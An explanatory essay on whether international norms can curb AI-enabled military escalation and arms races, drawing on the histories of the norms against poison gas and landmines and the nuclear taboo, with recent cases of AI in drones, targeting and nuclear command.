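# Norms against AI-enabled military escalation and arms races

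## Military AI, escalation and arms races: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or summarising a report. Armed forces use it to find targets, plan air campaigns and guide drones. They are also testing it on the sensor data that would give warning of a nuclear attack, and governments have come to treat the most capable systems as a source of national power. Diplomats and scientists worry especially that AI will make wars spread or intensify, and that rivals will push each other into building it too fast. Many of them look to norms for protection. A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind should behave, and those who breach it are expected to justify themselves. Norms can be written into treaties but can also exist without them.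 Little treaty law covers military AI. Mother Jones reported that a United Nations conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended in November 2026 with two more years of talks and no binding rules.

### Four military uses of AI

"AI" is too broad a term to be useful in an argument about war. Participants at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 complained that debate becomes unproductive when people treat AI as a single thing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Four uses need separating because people make different decisions in each.

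An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States has proposed a similar definition to the United Nations. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note that critics object to this definition because it would include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count Israel's Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, as an early autonomous weapon, though it had only simple tracking functions.

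The closest confirmed case with modern AI comes from Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that in June 2026 the country's defence ministry described strike drones that operators fly to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The ministry lists automated target detection and engagement among the drones' advantages, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). Yet in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the ministry maintained that a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if sending a drone into the grid counts as that decision, but not every government would agree that it does.

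Most Ukrainian drones leave more to the operator. With "last-mile targeting", which the Kyiv Independent calls fairly standard on small attack drones, the pilot clicks on an object on the screen and the drone keeps heading for it even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that a new interceptor automated 95% of an engagement with a Russian attack drone, but the operator still picked the target with one click. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned".

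A decision-support system is software that gives a commander assessments, targets or options but does not itself act. One example comes from the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using advanced AI tools, which he said could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the systems. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the operations, who said the tools included the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform made by the company Palantir, and that Maven was running Claude, a language model from the AI company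 Anthropic.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes answers by making this prediction over and over. Developers train such models further to follow instructions, so one model can summarise intelligence, write code or play a president in a simulated crisis.

Human control, in the full sense, requires that a person with time, information and authority makes the decision to use force. CSET recounts that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, since many people work in parallel and planners can prepare lists before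 a war begins. Cooper's assurance that humans decide last doesn't show this either, because it addresses only their authority.

His remark also illustrates a norm. Cooper praised the speed of his tools and added that people still give the orders, presumably because he expected his audience to want that assurance. The Ukrainian ministry did much the same. An officer announcing a faster radio would not feel obliged to add this. Such assurances are evidence that an expectation exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone meets it.

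Nuclear command and control comprises the people, sensors, communication links and procedures a state uses to monitor its nuclear weapons and to order and carry out their launch. Richard Correll, the commander of American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission, in analysing and interpreting large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, quotes this testimony in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), along with a formal American commitment to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use.

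The risk of using AI in nuclear operations depends on the task. A Federation of American Scientists roundtable sorted the possible uses into eight groups, including research, maintenance, planning, communications and the monitoring of other states' launches. The most extreme use would be automated authority to launch. Participants thought research might carry less risk and support for decision-making could carry extreme risk. American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but human operators interpret the sensor data, writes Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. The Pentagon is exploring software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. Agahi worries that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a real threat. For the Pentagon,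 nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, according to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems are not themselves weapons, so developing them is a military use only in a loose sense, but it is on the list because governments expect them to improve intelligence, planning and weapons together. In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to build an "AI-first" force, subtitled *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*. The Federation of American Scientists observes that the strategy presents AI adoption as a race. According to a summary by AGSI, a think tank on the Arab Gulf states, the White House's AI Action Plan treats AI in warfighting and cooperation with partners on export controls as pillars of US technological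 advantage.

Humans decide which systems to build, how quickly to build them, and how much to test them first. In the United States, private companies make most of those decisions. The Federation's roundtable put current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The US government ran the Manhattan Project itself, but it is not the main builder of frontier AI.

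Systems can move between these categories. If Manson's sources are right, Claude, a frontier model, became part of a targeting platform. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some munitions can switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attack during a mission, and that an advisory program may influence a lethal decision without carrying it out. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons would not cover the advisory program.

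### Escalation, arms races and deterrence

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Strategists usually classify it by what the people in charge intended. In deliberate escalation, a government raises the stakes on purpose, as Iran does when it strikes oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz as well as American forces. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts on purpose but doesn't realize that its opponent will see the act as escalation. Kimball gives the example of a cyberattack on a network for conventional forces, which the victim mistakes for an attack on its nuclear arsenal because the same network serves both. In accidental escalation, no one in authority chose the act. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI-powered weapon on border patrol whose software classifies warning shots as hostile and returns fire.

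This classification matters for norms because they can only influence choices. The prospect of disgrace may stop a leader from ordering a strike, but it has no effect on a software fault. To prevent the accident at the border, a norm would have to influence the earlier decision about whether to station an armed machine there and what tests to require first.

An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each side builds because the other does. A government that buys missiles for prestige, or to please a manufacturer, is not in an arms race. Nuclear weapons are a current example of how a race could start. New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired early in 2026, and Kimball fears that both countries will now enlarge their arsenals and set off a wider build-up. AI adds a further difficulty because nobody knows how useful the weapons are. Simmons-Edler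 and colleagues argue that policymakers may overestimate the effect of AI weapons for fear of investing too little, and that rivals may then respond in kind. The Iran war gives this argument some support. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and the war was still going on nine months after the first strikes.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. A government that could seize a neighbour's province may hold back because it expects to lose its own capital in return. Kimball says deterrence requires the capability to inflict unacceptable harm and the resolve to do it, and the opponent has to believe in both. Between nuclear powers, capability has to include a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear first strike. The standard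 example is a missile submarine hidden in the ocean, which could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed every airfield and silo on land.

AI could weaken that assurance even if it has no role in launching weapons. Hidden forces look less safe if software can find submarines and mobile launchers in sensor data, or if a government merely believes that a rival's software can. Kimball expects this to increase the incentive to strike first in a crisis, or to build more weapons in peacetime. The roundtable raised the same fear, that states would feel compelled to use their weapons before losing them. An advance in image analysis that appears civilian could therefore contribute to both escalation and an arms race.

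### What a norm can forbid

A norm may forbid using a weapon, building it, or competing recklessly to build it. Norms on use allow having the weapon but forbid certain uses of it, while norms on building forbid having it. A norm on racing is stranger because it permits the weapon but condemns pursuing it so fast, or with so little care, that everyone ends up in more danger.

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 shows how plainly a norm on use can be stated, and how easily others can see a breach. One aircraft destroyed a city with one bomb, and the American government announced what it had done. A rule against repeating the act needs hardly any definitions. (AI weapons are already harder in this respect. Wreckage may show that a drone hit a truck without showing whether a person or a program selected the truck.)

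Norms on building weapons require more verification. In an essay published with the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explains why such verification is feasible for nuclear weapons. Only two isotopes are suitable for their cores, so inspectors can define a significant quantity of each and account for it. Even so, detection was uncertain at first. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces in the air, but analysts disagreed over whether they came from a weapon, and President Truman seems to have doubted the Soviet bomb well past that year. For AI, people often propose counting "compute", meaning high-performance computer hardware. Panda thinks the comparison has serious limits, because data, training methods and system design also matter, and no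 one can say in advance how much compute is dangerous. An AI breakthrough might also go unnoticed for a while, since it need not leave physical traces as a nuclear test does.

Norms on racing are even harder to put into words, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows. The treaty commits its members to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race, but it sets no pace and no ceiling. Kimball reports that at the treaty's 2026 review conference, the five nuclear powers it recognises had every passage removed that would have committed them to begin "negotiations on disarmament" or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" instead, and the conference still failed to agree. After more than half a century, the parties cannot settle what the duty currently requires of them, so it is difficult to show that a state has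 broken it.

Breaches are hard to observe because recklessness consists largely of things left undone. Panda lists incentives to rush deployment and to cut corners on certification and testing. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its owner skipped tests or what the data centre is for. Companies pay for most AI research with commercial customers in mind, and a data centre looks the same whether its owner wants to sell software or to overtake a foreign rival.

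One way to avoid this problem is to replace the vague duty with a number. Kimball proposes that the five powers freeze their strategic launchers at present levels, which he gives as fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China and about 96 for Britain and France combined. Launchers are large enough for governments to count one another's from a distance. A treaty capping compute, which Panda mentions among current proposals, would similarly set a numerical limit for AI, but he objects that compute is a poor guide to danger. A cap also wouldn't prevent a company or ministry that stays under the limit from skipping its tests.

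Nuclear weapons have attracted norms of all these kinds, some far more successful than others, which is why so much thinking about AI begins with them. One question is how those norms formed and what strengthens or weakens them. Another is whether the arguments for or against deterrence apply to AI. Many governments credit deterrence with keeping the nuclear peace, but it relies on visible capabilities and believable threats, and it is far from obvious that those arguments still hold when the asset in dispute is a frontier model trained by a private company. Opponents of nuclear weapons can also point to the destruction of Hiroshima and to its survivors. Panda suspects that AI may never have such a moment and will spread more as electricity did, gradually and through ordinary use. If he is right, it is unclear whether forecasts of a catastrophe can build support for norms on AI in the way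 that the memory of Hiroshima has for norms on nuclear weapons.

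## How a norm against a weapon forms, spreads and weakens

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how international norms form, a "life cycle" with three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments, then many others quickly follow, and eventually hardly anyone thinks of questioning the norm. Many norms never get past the first stage.

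### The life cycle

The first stage, emergence, depends on norm entrepreneurs, people or organizations that campaign for others to accept a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He wanted armies to spare wounded soldiers and the medical staff who treated them. Commanders at the time regarded captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war, so he had to persuade them that they could spare these people and still win. A new norm always has to compete with older ideas about what is proper, so entrepreneurs choose their words carefully. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress under that name, because many societies value male circumcision. They did much better once they described the practice as mutilation and violence against women.

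Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain why people campaign for a new norm without appealing to empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. Governments have a more ordinary reason to listen while a norm is emerging: pressure from their own citizens. Before 1930, for example, no country gave women the vote without a strong domestic movement demanding it.

Emergence ends at a tipping point, when enough governments have accepted the norm for the rest to start following. As a rough rule, this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 states, about a third of the total at the time, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Which states adopt a norm also matters. A ban on landmines achieves little if no country that makes or uses them joins, and some states influence others because of their moral standing.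 Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third criterion tentative and concede that nobody has explained why norms tip. Their examples are also all norms that succeeded, so these cases don't show that a norm accepted by a third of states will spread to the others.

In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm even if few people at home are asking for it. States that already accept it praise those that follow and censure or penalise those that don't. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three motives for adopting it. The first is legitimation. Citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so a bad reputation abroad can weaken it at home. The second is conformity, as governments may want to show that they belong among "European" or "liberal" states. The third is esteem, as leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves.

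By the third stage, internalisation, compliance has become a habit, and professions such as the military and the law teach the norm in training. Few people now debate whether medics should have immunity in war, for example, and this lack of debate makes such strong norms hard to study.

### Consequences and appropriateness

Suppose a general has gas shells and faces an enemy dug into caves. He may ask what the gas would gain him and how the enemy or his own government would respond. Political scientists call this the logic of consequences. Or he may ask what kind of situation he is in and what an officer of his country is supposed to do in it, which is the logic of appropriateness. The second can be just as demanding, since duties conflict and he has to choose between them.

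The logics of consequences and appropriateness are difficult to separate in practice. A president who renounces gas because he fears bad press is calculating consequences, but he would have no bad press to fear if readers didn't find gas disgraceful. Norm entrepreneurs also combine the two logics, since they calculate how to change what other people want. Because both logics often lead to the same restraint, restraint alone doesn't show which was at work. The informative cases are those where a weapon would have helped and nobody could have retaliated.

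### Poison gas

Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* traces the moral argument against gas from the Hague peace conferences, which began in 1899, to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. At the first conference, governments renounced shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it across the lines, and the Allies soon used gas as well. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but it left governments free to make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it if it was used against them.

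The early history fits the life cycle only loosely. Women's suffrage began with movements inside states, whereas Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, trace this norm largely to dealings between states. They also think chance played a major part. Price denies that gas is more terrible than other weapons. He thinks the prohibition lasted partly because gas was associated with poison, which older rules already forbade.

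Italy broke the Geneva Protocol by using gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and nobody punished it for doing so. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion itself, and it lifted them once Italy had won.

Yet the main European powers did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. According to Price and Tannenwald, scholars widely agree on three reasons: each side had threatened to retaliate, governments and publics abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that the norm against gas also lay behind the first and third reasons. Armies were unready largely because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming standard equipment. Fear of retaliation did not stop firebombing or submarine attacks on civilian ships, so something must have made gas seem different.

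Iraq used gas in its war against Iran for much of the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with it at Halabja in 1988. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in that war but imposed no penalty. Sanctions came only after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and intrusive inspections only after it lost the war of 1991. Finnemore and Sikkink say that written rules against these weapons were essential for coordinating that response, which seems right, although it was the invasion that prompted it.

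The next large chemical attack came in Syria in 2013. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that it was strengthening the norm, because both sides denied responsibility, the outcry was widespread and Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. His verdict came early, before the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within days, and international inspectors later held the Syrian government responsible.

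Punishment has therefore been erratic, and a norm that depended on it would probably have collapsed by now. Price puts more weight on what violators say. In a radio interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he said that those who used gas but would not admit it helped to mark it as aberrant. When the interview aired, all but six countries had signed the convention.

### Anti-personnel mines

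The landmine campaign follows the life cycle much more closely. In 1992 a group of non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They argued that mines stay in the ground after the soldiers leave and explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the chain from cause to injury is short, as it is with mines. Campaigners used graphic pictures of the injuries, and survivors such as Tun Channereth of Cambodia spoke for the campaign.

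Governments first took up landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the talks on autonomous weapons also take place. Decisions there require consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. A review conference in 1995 and 1996 banned blinding lasers but only tightened the restrictions on mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, went outside the convention and invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban, which had yet to be negotiated. Governments willing to accept a ban settled the text in Oslo, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, failed to get one and did not join the treaty.

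By May 1997, about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's total, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. France and Britain, which both produced mines, joined them in the middle of the year, and Nelson Mandela's South Africa influenced other African governments. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 122 signatures in two days that December, a cascade that came five years after the campaign was founded.

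Axworthy's method let the willing states write a clear rule with no exceptions, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. For a while, the norm still seemed to influence the United States. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the country made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024.

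### Telling a broken norm from a dying one

People often break norms without ending them. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, criticize much recent research for treating norms as fixed constraints that are either strong or weak. They prefer to study norm contestation, meaning dispute over what a norm means, when it applies or whether it binds. Governments can appeal to several norms at once, and they build coalitions around the reading that suits them. A government can therefore weaken a norm while claiming to support it. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, describe states that sign on to a norm for the sake of their reputation without changing what they do, and others that stretch a rule to cover their own conduct.

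In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped the geographic limits on American mine use and let commanders decide when to deploy "non-persistent" mines, which are designed to stop working after a time. The Mine Ban Treaty bans these too, as Abramson points out. But campaigners' main complaint is that mines go on maiming people for decades, and the label "non-persistent" implies that these mines won't. It may therefore encourage other governments to think that the norm only ever covered old-fashioned mines.

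Four reactions help show whether a breach is doing lasting damage to a norm. A violator that denies the act, as both sides did in Syria, concedes that it was shameful. A violator that justifies the act still acknowledges the norm, as Finnemore and Sikkink observed of US explanations for its mines in Korea. A justification leaves the rule intact if it pleads an emergency, but not if it calls the rule foolish. Condemnation is most informative when it comes from the violator's allies. Imitation is the most worrying reaction, because a government that copies the breach is spending money and taking risks in the belief that it can go unpunished.

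### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Until 2025 no country had left the landmine treaty. That March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, citing Russia's growing military threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, writes that they wanted every available tool against possible Russian aggression. Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April.

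The states' explanations for leaving the Mine Ban Treaty differ mainly in emphasis. VOV World's *Three Baltic States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Lithuania's defence minister spoke of strengthening deterrence and defence, and that all three Baltic states told the United Nations their security requirements had changed. Finland, like the others, pointed to the danger since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Poland cited national defence and Ukraine's experience. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International objected that nobody had produced data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*.

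Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must give six months' notice to withdraw and may not leave during an armed conflict. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Ukraine was at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including types delivered by drone.

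The treaty banning antipersonnel mines had 162 members in November 2026, down from 166 a year earlier, after five countries left and Lebanon joined. Another 35 countries are outside it, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

The five governments announced their withdrawals openly and followed the exit procedure, which shows respect for the law. Their openness also shows very little embarrassment, which is a bad sign for the stigma. Their justifications are less damaging than they might have been, because they rest on the Russian threat and would not help a country without such a neighbour.

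The condemnation was broad but mild. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) lists at least 22 member states, about one in eight, among the objectors, along with the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates. At their meeting in December 2025, the members expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said was too weak. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) records that even Canada, which had led the effort to ban landmines, expressed regret but also blamed Russia.

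Imitation looks serious within the region. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the campaign's annual report, which says Poland is moving to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and could begin production by the end of 2026. Finland has announced the purchase of a million, and a Lithuanian deputy minister told Reuters that his country would order tens of thousands, LRT (2025) reports. But the five countries that left the treaty all border Russia, and no country further away has followed them. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. Of the 162 members, 157 report having no stockpile, and members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

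Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but this count is a poor measure of the norm against mines because it includes people who stepped on devices left from old wars. Better evidence suggests that the norm is failing along Russia's border and no longer restrains the US government, though most countries still follow it.

### Do states ban only what they don't need?

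Realists, who explain what states do by power and security, argue that governments give up weapons they have little use for and take them back when that changes. The Baltic states joined the landmine treaty between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO and when a Russian invasion seemed remote. They left once an invasion seemed more likely. The great powers that expected to need mines never joined. The withdrawals came from exactly the countries a realist would have picked, which is awkward for anyone who believes in norms.

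The reply points to restraint that cost something. American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, though Price and Tannenwald judge that it would have been enormously effective there and that Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. They list other wars in which armies could have used gas without fearing gas in return, including those in Korea and Algeria. They also deny that gas was simply useless, since military establishments assessed it favourably on many occasions. (Similar arguments surround the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945.)

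A realist can answer some of this by arguing that, at least until Germany surrendered in May 1945, using gas in the Pacific might have ended the mutual restraint in Europe. But this argument explains restraint by the fragility of a shared rule, which is close to what realism's opponents believe.

A state's need for a weapon is also hard to establish. Ploszka's complaint about the missing data suggests that Poland's need for mines was partly a judgement made under fear, and Norway made a different judgement. If the only evidence that a state didn't need a weapon is that it gave the weapon up, the realist claim can't be proved wrong and doesn't explain why states give weapons up.

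I think this reply has limits, however, because the countries that showed restraint to their own disadvantage were mostly not fighting for survival. Ukraine is, and it broke the treaty. Norms seem able to keep a weapon out of an army's plans and to damage the reputation of governments that use it. There is much less evidence that they hold when leaders think their country may not survive.

### A checklist of norm strength

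Sweijs and Romansky name three conditions that help a norm spread: key states can accept it, others can check compliance, and someone can enforce it. The signs below apply to a norm that already exists. Those that involve some sacrifice by a government deserve more weight than those that are only talk.

| What to look at | The norm is holding if | The norm is weakening if |
|---|---|---|
| Violators' words | they deny the act or plead an emergency | they say the rule itself is wrong |
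| Violators' friends | they condemn the breach | they excuse it |
| Other states | they hold back after a breach | they buy, make or use the weapon too |
| Non-members | they mostly behave as if bound | they drop limits they had set themselves |
| Military planning | armies don't stock the weapon or train with it | it returns to budgets and doctrine |
| Hard cases | states abstain when the weapon would help and nobody could retaliate | states abstain only while it is useless to them |

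## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Nuclear powers have lost wars since then, some to opponents that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Scholars give four main explanations for this restraint, only one of which depends on a belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong.

The best-known explanation is deterrence, meaning that leaders don't strike because the enemy, or a nuclear-armed ally of the enemy, could strike back. Another is that the weapons are rarely useful. Guerrillas seldom offer a target big enough for an atomic bomb, fallout can drift over friendly troops, and conventional bombs can often destroy the same targets. Leaders may also fear setting a precedent, since a government that uses the bomb on a weak enemy makes it easier for others to use it later. The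 last explanation is a taboo, a norm so strong that leaders rule out using the weapons without weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

A taboo should restrain states even in situations where the other explanations imply that restraint would weaken. Deterrence gives a state little reason to hold back against an enemy that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. If states hold back only because the weapons lack a military use, restraint should end when a suitable target appears. Fear of setting a precedent should fade once another state has set it.

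### Wars in which nobody could retaliate

Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, started from wars in which deterrence should have had little effect. The United States alone had nuclear weapons until 1949 and kept an overwhelming lead for years afterwards, yet it used none in Korea. In Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshimas, but no nuclear weapons. Britain did not use its nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using its own, and the United States used none in the Gulf War of 1991. A more recent example is the war the United States has fought against Iran since February 2026, also without using nuclear weapons.

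China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all attacked nuclear powers' forces without having nuclear weapons of their own. Tannenwald suggests that they may have expected the norm against using nuclear weapons to protect them. They may equally have reasoned that a nuclear strike would gain their enemy little, so these attacks are weak evidence for a norm.

She argues that no explanation of the restraint is complete without the taboo, which she defines as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. She doesn't claim that it explains all or even most of the restraint. Because restraint alone can't prove that people held this belief, her evidence has to come from what they said and wrote at the time. She also thinks the taboo changed how people classify weapons. By marking nuclear weapons as unacceptable, it may have shielded conventional ones from criticism, as seems to have happened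 with the bombing of Vietnam.

The line between nuclear and conventional weapons was not obvious at first. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could obtain them. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, credits the taboo against using them largely to a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and governments without nuclear weapons. The US government resisted the taboo because it wanted to rely on nuclear weapons for security. This history is hard for realists to explain, because they would expect the most powerful states to write the rules. Tannenwald also admits that the taboo is unusual, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries own nuclear weapons and prepare to use them.

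### The Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. By the end of that year, the United States had roughly 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had only a handful. In late November, Chinese troops were routing the American and other United Nations forces. When reporters pressed President Truman about the bomb on November 30, he said that its use was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide. Pauly (2010) writes in *Containing the Atom* that this was untrue, but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to beg Truman not to use the bomb.

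Truman had already shown qualms in August 1945, when he halted the atomic bombing of Japan and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible", according to Unredacted's *Seven Decades After Hiroshima, Is There Still a Nuclear Taboo* (2015). His officials also expected objections abroad. The 1950 strategy paper NSC-68, quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that Americans would probably support a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that many people would doubt its justice, especially in Western Europe. During the Korean War another official wrote that even if atomic and conventional bombing had identical military results, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different".

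Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was more willing to use the bomb. In February he suggested the area around Kaesong as a good target for tactical atomic weapons. In May his National Security Council backed a plan for a wider war, with atomic strikes, in case the armistice talks failed, but the talks succeeded in July. That October his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that they must "manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". Tannenwald opens her book's chapter on Korea with the remark.

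She reads such documents as evidence that officials faced an obstacle that deterrence can't explain. Dulles's wish to remove the taboo implies that it existed. Goddard and Larkin similarly summarise her as arguing that many of Eisenhower's advisers thought atomic weapons would work, but that worry about the public reaction at home and abroad held him back. Like a leader's fear of bad press over using gas, this worry was a calculation based on other people's disgust.

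A sceptic can accept all these documents and still conclude that American leaders held back out of prudence, not because of a taboo. Bombs were scarce, and the generals wanted them for a war in Europe. Korea's mountains offered few good targets, and a bomb that failed to stop the Chinese army would have made the whole arsenal less frightening. The Soviet Union could also have retaliated without nuclear weapons, by sending troops into West Germany. Eisenhower's council discussed targets and backed a plan, so its members evidently didn't find nuclear use unthinkable. Dulles's remark shows that the secretary of state didn't share the taboo either.

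By a strict definition of a taboo, the sceptic is right about 1953. The men who would have given the order weighed the advantages and disadvantages of using the bomb, and Tannenwald concedes that the early norm was not yet a full taboo. But she has good evidence that, within five years of Hiroshima, other people's revulsion had made the bomb politically harder to use. The documents can't show how much this mattered compared with the shortage of bombs and targets. The United States kept fighting with conventional weapons despite heavy losses, and Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* treats that choice as the precedent for later restraint.

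### What people say they would support

Governments have seriously considered using nuclear weapons only a few times, so researchers have turned to survey experiments. They randomly assign people to groups that read different versions of the same story, then ask them what they would do. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to the difference between the versions.

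*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) surveyed Americans about a strike on a hypothetical al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory, varying how much more likely a nuclear strike was to succeed than a conventional one. About one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to work, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. The paper concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and mostly cares about military utility.

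Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave Americans a version of Truman's choice in 1945. In the scenario, the United States is at war with Iran, and the president can either continue a ground invasion, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to force a surrender. One group read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and another that it would kill two million. More than half of respondents preferred the bomb to the invasion, and almost 60% would have approved of the president dropping it. A majority put American troops and war aims ahead of foreign civilians' lives, even when millions would die.

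Schwartz ran similar experiments in the United States and India and varied which country used the weapon. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, he wrote in Lawfare, and support was no lower when an ally or partner used the weapon than when their own government did. If that is right, NSC-68 may have overestimated how badly foreigners would react. However, none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons.

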